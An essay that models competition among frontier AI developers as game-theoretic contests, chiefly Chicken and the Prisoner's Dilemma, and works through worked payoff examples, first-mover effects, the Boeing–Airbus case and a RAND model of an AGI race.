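# The Race Among AI Developers as a Game of Chicken, and How First-Mover Advantage Changes the Outcome

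## The competitors, the prize and the basic games

The AI race is the competition among a few companies, known in the industry as frontier developers, to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Analysts often describe the race with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, but they disagree about which game it is. Some see Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Others see a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. A third group sees a coordination problem, and a fourth sees a war of attrition, in which the last company to stop spending takes the prize. The choice of game matters because it changes the predictions about who gives way, who keeps spending and when everybody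 loses.

### Who competes, and for what

Training and running the largest models takes more computing power than most firms can afford. Google and Meta build their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a supplier can also be a rival. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026.

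Some of what the developers compete for can go to only one of them. A site with a good power connection has one buyer, and a large government contract may have one winner. But customers can buy from several developers and switch between them. Chips fall between these cases. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can do this only while other users hold most of the supply. If the leading developers gain a much larger share, their growth will depend on how many chips the world makes, and a developer that gets more chips will more often leave fewer for the others.

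The largest prize is being the first to develop much more capable AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. They suggest that whoever develops it first could gain new markets, influence over standards, and strategic and military leverage. A company's survival may also be at stake. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as having AI do the work of improving AI. Without that, the company expects to lose to its rivals.

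### The payoff table

The simplest models have two developers, each choosing to race or to restrain without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first entry is the row developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **Developer races** | T, S | P, P |

T is the payoff from racing alone, R is the payoff to each when both restrain, S is the payoff from restraining alone, and P is the payoff to each when both race. The letters stand for temptation, reward, sucker and punishment, the usual names in work on the Prisoner's Dilemma (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997).

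Writers use "race" and "restrain" for different acts, so two analysts who disagree about the game are sometimes talking about different decisions. Racing may mean building data centres at full scale or releasing stronger models with less safety work. Restraining may mean pausing, spending less or leaving the market.

An example with two hunters, also from the encyclopedia, introduces the terms for a game's possible outcomes. Each hunter chooses to hunt either a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who chooses a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

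If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with probabilities that leave each indifferent between its options. Here, each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Hunting stag is then worth 3/4 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither hunter gains by changing.

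Neither hunter here has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. If the value of a hare rises to 5, hunting hare becomes the dominant strategy for both, and the only equilibrium left is for both to hunt hare.

### Four games and a fifth

The order of the four payoffs determines which game the developers are in. Oye's essay on relations between states, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), gives the orderings for the first three games below. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) gives the orderings for all four games in T, R, S, P notation, with Chicken called Snowdrift.

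| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | Best reply if the rival restrains | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Race | Restrain |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | Race | Race |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | Restrain | Race |
| Harmony | R, S, T, P | Restrain | Restrain |

Chicken predicts that one developer races and the other yields, but not which one. If both choose at random, they will sometimes both race. The Prisoner's Dilemma predicts that both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The Stag Hunt predicts that both race or both restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. (In some versions, including the hunters' example, T and P are equal or in reverse order, but the prediction is the same.) Harmony predicts that both restrain themselves, even without an agreement.

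A fifth ordering, T, P, R, S, is called Deadlock. Both players race, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they prefer this to mutual restraint, so an agreement to hold back would not help them. Oye advises anyone who observes a conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to cooperate. The advice applies to AI, since a single round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a Deadlock. Its payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two developers who both skip safety earn more than two who both take care. Only the risk that accumulates over many rounds changes this. Once constant unsafe play carries more than about a 13 per cent chance of losing everything, both players would do better overall by staying safe, and the game becomes a real dilemma.

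The fact that several companies are spending at full speed is therefore weak evidence for any one model. Companies would do the same in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Deadlock, a Stag Hunt in which nobody trusts anybody, or a game of Chicken in which nobody has swerved yet.

### Committing first and finishing first

Writers on the AI race use "first-mover advantage" in two senses. One is the advantage of committing first, by making a visible, irreversible choice before the rival chooses. The standard illustration is the driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. A developer makes a similar but less final commitment when it publicly signs a contract for capacity that it cannot easily cancel.

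The other sense is the prize for finishing first, which is the difference in payoff between reaching the goal first and second. Abraham and colleagues explicitly use the phrase this way. In their model, two countries choose at the same moment, exactly one of them develops AGI, and "first" refers only to that result. The first country receives A and the second receives B, so the prize is A − B. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this prize the "winner's advantage" in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. It runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all.

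A larger prize for finishing first changes the payoffs in the table, while an early commitment changes the order of play, so that the second developer sees the first one's choice before making its own. A company can have either advantage without the other. It may sign for the biggest data centre before anyone else and still reach AGI second, or it may reach AGI first even though all the developers committed at the same time.

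### Commercial ruin and catastrophe

"Mutual destruction" has a similar double meaning. In the commercial version, two firms build for a market that can repay only one. Developers face this risk because they must buy capacity long before they know their revenue. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that if he bought computing power to match $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". His example concerns a firm that misjudges its own growth, but losing customers to a competitor would cause the same shortfall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's commitments to cloud providers are fixed, while its customers can leave at any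 time. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, but also finds that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so bankruptcy is a risk for the company rather than its present condition.

In the other version, racing makes the technology dangerous to everyone, including people outside the race. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

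*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the two losses apart in a single formula. A firm that deploys AGI before its rival can expect

(chance that the AGI is aligned × the firm's share of its value) − (chance that it is misaligned × D) − I,

where "aligned" means that the system does what its makers intend, D is the damage from a global catastrophe, and I is the money that the firm has sunk into the attempt. A firm that stays out never pays I. It still suffers D if its rival's system goes wrong.

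### To race too, or to yield

Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in the order of S and P. When the rival races, a developer does better to yield in Chicken and to race in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who applies either label to the AI race has to show which response is better. The Stag Hunt matches the Prisoner's Dilemma when the rival races, but when the rival holds back, a developer does better to hold back too, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it does better to race.

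Where the danger is commercial, the market may be unable to repay two build-outs. A firm that yields by withdrawing then takes a small loss instead of the large one it would take by staying in alongside its rival, so S is greater than P. But a developer that has already committed to years of payments for computing power still owes them if it leaves the market. For that firm, S may be hardly better than P, or worse.

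A firm that yields, however, is still exposed to catastrophe. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a model in which firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative. Since their rivals are racing anyway and a disaster would hit them whether or not they stayed in the market, they may as well try to win. Yielding then helps only to the extent that it makes a disaster less likely.

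How far that is can be calculated in the model of Roussel and colleagues, which concerns states and not firms. Each state races or pauses. The winner's system is safe for certain if the winner paused, and safe with probability s = 0.85 if it raced. Catastrophe costs both states C, measured against a safe win worth 1. Write W for the winner's advantage, q for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B for the speed that racing gains, which equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state then prefers to pause under these conditions:

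- if the rival pauses, when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- if the rival races, when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race (W = 1, q = 1/2) with σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second is about 8.9. The gap is wide because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to about 12, since its racing rival will probably win, and cuts its own chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 18. When C is below 1.6, both states race. Between the two thresholds the game is a Stag Hunt, and above 8.9 it is Harmony.

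Chicken is missing from this list. It would require the second threshold to lie below the first, with C between them, and under the two formulas, that never happens for a positive C, whatever the other numbers. This result comes largely from the model's assumption that the danger depends only on how careful the winner was, which makes two racers scarcely more dangerous than one. If a second racer made catastrophe far more likely, for instance because each cut more corners to stay level, yielding could be the better reply and the game could be Chicken.

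The two developers may also rank the outcomes differently. A company with a large income from other business may prefer to keep racing even if its rival races too, while a smaller company in the same position would rather yield. If racing is the richer company's best choice whatever its rival does, and the smaller company knows this, there is no standoff, because the richer company will race and the smaller one will yield.

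## The case for Chicken: room for only one winner

The case for Chicken is strongest when the market can repay only one developer's investment and each firm would rather drop out than stay in alongside a rival.

Writers often support the comparison by pointing to the size of the prize. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes AI development as increasingly a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first developer to reach key capabilities takes a disproportionate share of the rewards. But a prize for one winner creates a game of Chicken only if competing is also expensive. Suppose the prize is worth V and each competitor spends K. A firm that competes alone earns V − K. Two competitors with equal chances each expect V/2 − K, and a firm that leaves before spending anything earns nothing. If its rival stays, a firm does better by leaving only when K is more than half of V. With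 a prize of 300 and a cost of 200, a firm competing alone earns 100, while two competing firms each expect to lose 50.

### Staying, leaving and colliding

Write G for the profit of a firm that stays alone and L for the loss to each firm if both stay.

| | Rival stays | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays** | −L, −L | G, 0 |
| **Firm leaves** | 0, G | 0, 0 |

(In standard Chicken, a player who yields does better if the other yields too. Here it gets 0 either way, but the best replies are the same.)

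The game has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which each firm makes a definite choice. In each, one firm stays and the other leaves. The firm that stays would give up G by leaving, and the firm that leaves would lose L by returning.

In the mixed equilibrium, each firm stays with a probability p that makes its rival indifferent between staying and leaving. Leaving earns 0, so staying must also earn 0 on average:

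(1 − p) × G − p × L = 0, which gives p = G/(G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 50, each firm stays with probability 2/3. Both stay 4 times in 9, exactly one stays 4 times in 9, and both leave 1 time in 9. A firm that stays has a 1/3 chance of earning 100 and a 2/3 chance of losing 50, so its expected profit is zero.

| G | L | Each firm stays | Both stay | Only one stays | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
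| 100 | 50 | 67% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 200 | 50 | 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

If G doubles while L stays the same, collisions rise from 44 per cent of cases to 64 per cent, and the expected profit is still zero. The winner earns more when there is one, but the two firms together lose exactly as much more in collisions. (The comparison holds L fixed. A larger V would also make staying together less costly, which can turn Chicken into a different game.)

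Doubling the loss instead makes collisions rarer but worse, and the firms' combined expected loss from them rises from about 44 to 50. This expected loss is highest when L equals G. It falls once L is greater than G, because the firms then become so cautious that the drop in collisions outweighs the larger loss from each one.

One round may not produce a winner, since both firms may stay or both may leave. If they keep playing with the same probabilities until exactly one remains, they need 2¼ rounds on average. *Entry and exit* (Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä, 2025) studies a related game in which identical firms respond to a change in market conditions by entering or leaving at random. There too, the market may take several periods to reach its new number of firms.

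### More than two firms

With N firms and room for one, there are N pure equilibria in which a single firm stays, one for each possible survivor. To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose that a firm loses L whenever at least one other firm stays, however many others there are. It is alone with probability (1 − p)^(N−1), and it is indifferent when

(1 − p)^(N−1) = L/(G + L), which gives p = 1 − [L/(G + L)]^(1/(N−1)).

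For G = 100 and L = 50, the results are as follows.

| Firms | Each firm stays | Nobody stays | Only one stays | Two or more stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 42% | 19% | 42% | 38% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% | 38% | 32% |

More competitors do not make a collision more likely here. A firm that stays always has a 2/3 chance of meeting at least one rival, so each firm must stay less often as the number of rivals grows. The chance that nobody builds rises from 11 to 30 per cent. If each firm lost more in a collision of five than in a collision of two, firms would stay out even more often.

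Levin and Smith (1994) find the same pattern in auctions that bidders must pay to enter. When there is room for only some of the N potential bidders, each enters with some probability, so the number who enter varies by chance between 0 and N.

### Which firm stays

In the mixed equilibrium, each firm stays with a probability that leaves its rival indifferent, so that probability depends on the rival's payoffs and not on the firm's own. Suppose either firm would earn 100 alone, but in a collision firm A would lose 50 and firm B only 25, because B could rent out its spare capacity. A has more to lose, yet it stays more often, with probability 100/125, or 80 per cent, while B stays with probability 100/150, or 67 per cent.

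*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, explains the same result for two firms with different entry costs. The equilibrium requires that both firms break even by entering. They could not if the firm with lower costs also entered more often, because it would then have the better chance of being alone as well. The notes add that if new pairs of firms played the game repeatedly, play might well settle into one of the pure equilibria instead. The lower-cost firm might always enter, or the higher-cost firm might intimidate it into staying out.

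To choose between the pure equilibria, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test called risk dominance. It compares what the firms would lose by departing from each equilibrium. Where A stays and B leaves, A would lose G_A by leaving and B would lose L_B by staying. This equilibrium risk-dominates the other if the product of those two losses is the larger one:

G_A × L_B > G_B × L_A, or equivalently G_A/L_A > G_B/L_B.

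The firm with the higher ratio of G to L therefore stays. In the example this is B, whose ratio is 4 against A's 2, so risk dominance reverses the ranking of the mixed equilibrium. B stays because it can tolerate more doubt about its rival. Staying is worthwhile for B if it thinks the chance that A stays is below 80 per cent, while the equivalent threshold for A is 67 per cent.

Risk dominance seems the better guide when firms differ in ways that everyone can see. Biologists make a similar distinction when they apply this game, which they call Hawk–Dove, to animals fighting over territory. In their models, if the animals can't tell their own role from their opponent's, the population settles on a mixture of fighting and yielding. If they can tell owner from intruder, animals in one role fight and those in the other yield.

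AI developers can see many of the differences between them, such as income from other business, but some differences may favor one firm and some another. One company may have the most cash and another the best model. If each believes its own ratio of G to L is higher, both will stay. If the firms are alike, risk dominance cannot determine which one wins.

### Avoiding a collision with a shared signal

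Two identical firms could still avoid a collision by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, A stays and B leaves, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Neither gains by breaking this rule, because the firm that is supposed to leave would lose 50 by staying. Each firm now expects to earn 50, compared with nothing when they chose independently. This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, in which players tie their choices to an outside signal and none of them gains by ignoring it.

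A private signal can do better than a public coin if both players gain from mutual restraint. The notes from Ohio State University include a game of Chicken in which each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields with probability 2/3 and gets about 4.67 on average.

Now suppose a mediator draws one of three cards with equal probability and privately tells each player the move on the card. On one card, both players yield. On each of the others, one player persists and the other yields. A player told to persist knows that the other will yield, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or persist, so it gets 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by persisting. Because both obey, they never collide, and the average payoff rises to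 5.

AI developers would need a signal that they all interpret the same way. A government's choice of a single contractor might serve as that signal for one contract, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for the whole market.

Talk alone achieves less. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies potential entrants to a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Costless, nonbinding announcements help the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. In the game above, talk would not help at all, because a firm that leaves gets 0, the same payoff it expects when the firms choose independently, so it has no reason to announce that it will leave.

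### Boeing, Airbus and a subsidy

The one-winner game is older than the AI race. In a well-known example from *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987), Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to produce a 150-seat aircraft. Economies of scale are so large that the world market has room for only one profitable producer.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
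| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

Boeing's profit comes first in each cell. The loss if both firms produce is small compared with the profit from producing alone, so in the mixed equilibrium each firm would produce with probability 100/105, or about 95 per cent, and both would produce about 9 times in 10. Krugman instead supposes that Boeing has a head start and can commit to producing before Airbus decides, in which case Airbus stays out.

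Krugman then adds a European subsidy of 10, which Airbus receives if it produces, whatever Boeing does. Europe must promise the money before Boeing is committed. Airbus now earns 5 if both companies produce and 110 if it produces alone, so it produces either way. Boeing would lose 5 by producing too, so it stays out. The subsidy of 10 raises Airbus's profit from 0 to 110, and 100 of that moves from America to Europe. With these numbers, any subsidy above 5 would have the same effect, because it would make production profitable for Airbus even if Boeing also produced. In a later version of the example, in the textbook Krugman (2015), a subsidy of 25 gives Airbus a profit of 125.

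If America also pays Boeing 10, both firms produce and earn 5 each, but each country has paid 10 and is 5 worse off. Net of the subsidy, each government gets 100 if it alone subsidises, 0 if only the other does, and −5 if both do. The governments are then in the same game of Chicken that their firms were in. Krugman warns that subsidies invite this kind of retaliation, though he sees his own example, a trade war over telecommunications equipment in Europe, as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

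For AI developers, public money could have the same effect as Europe's subsidy. Money from a rich parent company works differently because the group as a whole still bears the loss. The parent can help its AI business survive a collision, but this doesn't make the collision profitable.

### A real collision

Aircraft makers have also played Chicken in a real market. In the mid-1960s, American Airlines asked manufacturers for a large aircraft somewhat smaller than Boeing's planned 747, and Lockheed decided to build one, the L-1011 (Cabral and Kretschmer, 2001, *Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market*). Three months later McDonnell Douglas entered with the DC-10, although the general view was that the market probably had room for at most two firms, and Boeing was already one of them.

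McDonnell Douglas won the first order, from American Airlines, in February 1968. Lockheed won the next three large ones. McDonnell Douglas could still withdraw, because its contract let it cancel unless two other airlines ordered the DC-10 within ninety days. The next big customer, United Airlines, asked Lockheed to supply its plane with General Electric engines. Lockheed refused, perhaps because it thought it had already won. In April United ordered the DC-10, McDonnell Douglas stayed in the market, and both companies lost huge sums.

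Sharing the orders was costly because aircraft become much cheaper to build with practice. The companies expected variable costs of about $100 million for the first aircraft and $15.5 million for the 150th, at a selling price of $15–17 million. A firm that lost orders to its rival therefore had higher costs per aircraft.

Cabral argues in *Entry Mistakes* that such cases arise because firms often learn of their rivals' decisions too late, or take so long to build that several are investing at once. More firms may then enter than the market can sustain. AI developers face a similar difficulty because they order their capacity well in advance. But the aircraft case does not show that firms choose at random, since Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas could see each other's moves for much of the contest and may simply have expected too many sales. In the late 1960s, company estimates put the market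 at 1,000 to 1,300 wide-body aircraft over five years.

### Chicken among AI developers

Several commentators have described spending on AI as a game of Chicken. *A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken* names Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft as players. It argues that a company could gain a decisive advantage without improving its AI, either by keeping scarce equipment and power from its rivals or by pushing them into purchases they cannot sustain. The second tactic raises a rival's L in the notation above. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach (2026) asks "who blinks first?" and argues that competitive fear keeps companies spending while returns are uncertain. In March 2026 Dubach reported a projection that the free cash flow of Alphabet, Google's parent, would fall by about 90 per cent that year.

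Both writers compare the AI boom with earlier ones, but not all of their examples involve Chicken. The British railway boom of the 1840s fits best. It left three separate lines between Liverpool and Leeds, and if two of the companies had withdrawn, the third might have prospered. The crash of 2000 is a weaker precedent, because the network equipment maker Cisco lost 80 per cent of its value when demand fell short across the industry, and a rival's exit would not have restored that demand. If AI revenue falls short for every developer, they may all be ruined even though they were not playing Chicken.

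Long contracts for computing power weaken the case for Chicken, because a firm that leaves still owes the payments. If this debt is F, and G and L already include it, leaving yields −F instead of 0, and the probability of staying in the mixed equilibrium becomes (G + F)/(G + L). With G = 100, L = 50 and F = 20, each firm stays 80 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent. Once F reaches 50, a firm loses as much by leaving as by colliding, so neither firm has a reason to yield.

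A formal model of competing AI services finds something close to Chicken in a different decision, the choice of which customers to serve. In Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, firms offer predictions, and each user picks at random among the firms whose prediction is correct for that user. A firm's market share in a two-firm market is then

½ × (share of users it predicts correctly + share of users that only it predicts correctly).

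Suppose two firms can each choose between two models. Model 1 is right for 70 per cent of users, model 2 for 65 per cent, and both are right for 45 per cent. If both firms choose model 1, they get 35 per cent of users each, and if both choose model 2, they get 32.5 per cent each. If they choose differently, the firm with model 1 gets 47.5 per cent and the other gets 42.5 per cent. Each firm therefore wants to choose a different model from its rival, but would rather be the one with model 1. Einav and Rosenfeld prove that two firms will choose different models whenever the gap in accuracy is at most a third of the share of users for whom only one model is right. This chicken-like case was by far the more common in their experiments.

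The two researchers acknowledge that the resemblance to Chicken is limited. Firms that make the same choice still have customers, so there is no mutual destruction. The model also leaves out development costs. At equilibrium, neither firm can have more than twice the other's share, so the market has room for both rather than a single winner.

The order of moves matters a good deal in this model, but moving first doesn't always help, unlike in the usual story of Chicken, where the driver who commits first wins. Einav and Rosenfeld trained several kinds of model on three public datasets, letting each firm in turn pick the best response to its rivals' current models. With two firms, the second mover led in market share by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a median of 4.8. With three or more firms, the first mover usually did best. In one run with three firms, it took 36 per cent of the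 market with a model that was right for fewer than half of all users, because it had 28.5 per cent of the market to itself.

The second mover's advantage probably comes partly from firms' short-sightedness. Each firm responds to the models already on the market without considering how its rivals will react. In the two-model example, a first mover that looked ahead and could not change its choice later would take model 1 and leave its rival the smaller share.

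### When the collision is a catastrophe

In 2019 members of an online forum discussed a version of the race in which the shared loss is a catastrophe. One argued that, without coordination, every party would develop the technology as fast as possible and ignore the danger. Another replied by imagining two teams. The first has cut so many corners that its system has a 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its rival is slightly ahead, and the rival's system has a 98 per cent chance of causing one. If the first team commits to stopping, the rival no longer has to hurry and can finish with a risk of about 1 per cent.

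Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 to the first team, its own safe victory is worth 1, and its rival's safe victory is worth b. Stopping is then worth 0.99b, while carrying on is worth 0.01, even if the team is sure to finish first. So the team should stop unless it thinks its rival's safe victory is worth less than about a hundredth of its own. The first member accepted that the chance to de-escalate made the race something like a game of Chicken, in which each side tries to make the other back down first.

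In the forum example, whether stopping is better depends on how dangerous the race has become. If carrying on had a 50 per cent risk, stopping would be better only if b were above about 0.51. It depends even more on whether the rival slows down once it is alone. Stopping removes nearly all of the risk in this example because the rival does slow down. In the model of racing states described earlier, a pause by one state hardly lowered the risk because the other kept racing. With a third team close behind, the leader might not dare to slow down, and the team that yielded would have given up its chance of winning for very little reduction in risk.

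### If the market has room for several

The commercial case for Chicken fails if there is enough demand for every firm that wants to stay in the race to recover its investment. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives several reasons why the winner might not take all. More than one developer may reach advanced AI at about the same time, or rivals may obtain the same capabilities through espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology.

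These possibilities reduce what a single winner could earn without reducing what the firms have already spent. If three developers arrive together, each having spent an amount that only a monopolist could recover, they have reached the collision in Chicken. Even if a near-tie is evidence against a lasting monopoly, the game may still be ruinous for the firms.

Room for a second firm does not remove the problem if a third wants to enter. Suppose three firms each earn 100 if no more than two stay, and each loses 50 if all three do. In the mixed equilibrium, a firm is indifferent between staying and leaving when p² = 2/3, so each stays with probability 82 per cent, and all three stay 54 per cent of the time. The firms are playing Chicken over the last available place in the market, and they all stay more often than two firms did when competing for a single place.

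The prize shrinks when the market has room for more firms. Krugman raises this objection to his own aircraft example. If the market can support four or five firms, free entry will remove nearly all of the monopoly profit, and the benefit of a subsidy will pass to customers. A firm then has little to gain by driving out a rival, although it may still earn an ordinary return by staying.

If demand is large enough to repay all the firms, each does better by staying in the race even when its rivals stay. The trade publication R&D World interprets the spending race roughly this way. A company that holds back while its rivals invest may fall behind on capacity, talent and customers, so heavy spending is the safer choice for each, even if it leads to an arms race across the industry.

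## The case for the Prisoner's Dilemma: racing whatever the rival does

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike in Chicken, a developer races even when it is certain that its rival will too. Abraham and colleagues make the most explicit argument that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their model gives an exact condition under which it is one.

### Two countries and one breakthrough

The two countries in the model choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace, which takes resources away from reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B, a smaller payoff from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

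Acceleration also makes AGI more dangerous. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c when AGI arrives, even if the slower country develops it. This cost stands for misuse, loss of control over the system and instability between great powers. The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

These assumptions give the following expected payoffs for the country that chooses the row.

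| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

When the rival accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so c cancels out. Accelerating raises its chance of finishing first from x to one half, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and this is always positive. When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises the chance from one half to 1 − x. That is worth the same amount, but now it also brings on the cost c. Accelerating is therefore the better choice in both cases if

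(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Both countries then accelerate. Their chances are still even, so all they have achieved is to pay c, and each would have preferred that neither accelerated. (If c is larger than the left side, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, and the race is a coordination problem.)

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. The left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is greater than c. Each country expects 60 if both hold back and 50 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone expects 66, and one that holds back alone expects 34. A matters less than the gap between A and B. If the country that finished second could adopt the technology so easily that B rose to 60, the left side would fall to 8 and the dilemma would disappear. It would also disappear if caution slowed a country less, raising x to 0.4.

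In this model, yielding to a rival that races makes a country no safer, because the rival has already brought on the danger. The race is Chicken only if accelerating is the better choice against a cautious rival, which requires (0.5 − x)(A − B) to be greater than c, and the worse choice against a fast one, which requires the same quantity to be less than zero. Both can be true only if c is negative, meaning that haste makes the world safer, which Abraham and colleagues dismiss as implausible. They also say that a higher payoff for finishing second could produce Chicken, but with their own payoffs it does not while c is positive. They accept that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

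### From countries to firms

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer companies, and leave out the tactics of individual companies. The inequality still broadly applies to companies, but its terms change, mostly in ways that make a Prisoner's Dilemma more likely.

A company may bear only part of the harm it causes, since its owners can lose no more than they have invested. If it expected to bear a tenth of c, then in the example c would have to exceed 160, instead of 16, to stop it from racing. This reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the company's executives and shareholders would die too.

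There are also more than two companies, so one firm's restraint prevents the cost c only if every other firm holds back too. If a firm has four rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, all four will do so 41 per cent of the time. A firm that is sure another firm will race can ignore c when deciding whether to race.

But companies pay for their own data centres, whereas in the RAND model the only downside of accelerating is the shared danger. A country in the model therefore never has to consider whether it can afford to keep up, which may be the main question for a company. Governments can also impose the same limits on all the competing companies, while two countries can only agree on limits with each other.

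### Racing over many rounds

An AI race lasts for years, and the competitors can change course. In a second version of the model, the two countries choose their pace again in every round. The race continues after a round with probability p, and otherwise ends because somebody has developed AGI.

Until then both earn returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C per round if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

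Suppose first that each country must choose one pace for the whole race. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the left side is positive, so a country would have to earn more in the meantime by holding back than by racing alone. That seems unlikely for companies, because the one that races will usually have the better product to sell.

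Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. They might agree that both will hold back, but that if either accelerates, both will accelerate for the rest of the race. Game theorists call this threat of permanent retaliation a grim trigger. It sustains restraint when

c + [p/(1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the agreement. It incurs the cost c and gets the returns from joint racing instead of those from joint restraint. The right side is what it gains, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, and one round of higher returns if AGI does not.

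The condition is simpler if the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. It then becomes

(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

In the earlier example, a country that cheated gained 16 and lost 10. Now it gains the 16 only if the race ends before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the expected gain from cheating is 3.2 and the loss is still 10, so neither country cheats.

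A round in this model is the time it takes to notice that the other side has cheated. In the example, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, the threat works only when detection takes less than about nine months. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification. Spending is easier to verify for companies than for countries, because listed firms publish their capital spending every quarter, but no company publishes how much safety testing it has skipped.

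The result depends on two favourable assumptions, one of which is that a head start disappears after a round. A country's chance of winning depends only on how fast each country goes in the current round, so a country that cheats carries no lead into the next. If leads accumulate, retaliation comes too late to undo the damage, and cheating is worth more.

The other assumption is that the chance of reaching AGI stays constant. If it grows as the technology improves, so does the temptation to cheat, and an agreement is weakest just before AGI arrives. Countries that foresee this may start racing earlier. If they knew which round was the last, they would race in it whatever had happened before, so they would have no reason to hold back in the round before it, or in any earlier one.

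In a long race, the interim returns matter most. As p approaches 1, the threat works if C is greater than D and fails if C is smaller. D may well be greater if customers want more computing power than all the companies together can supply, because the companies would earn more by all building quickly than by all building slowly. In that case they would have no commercial reason to threaten each other into restraint.

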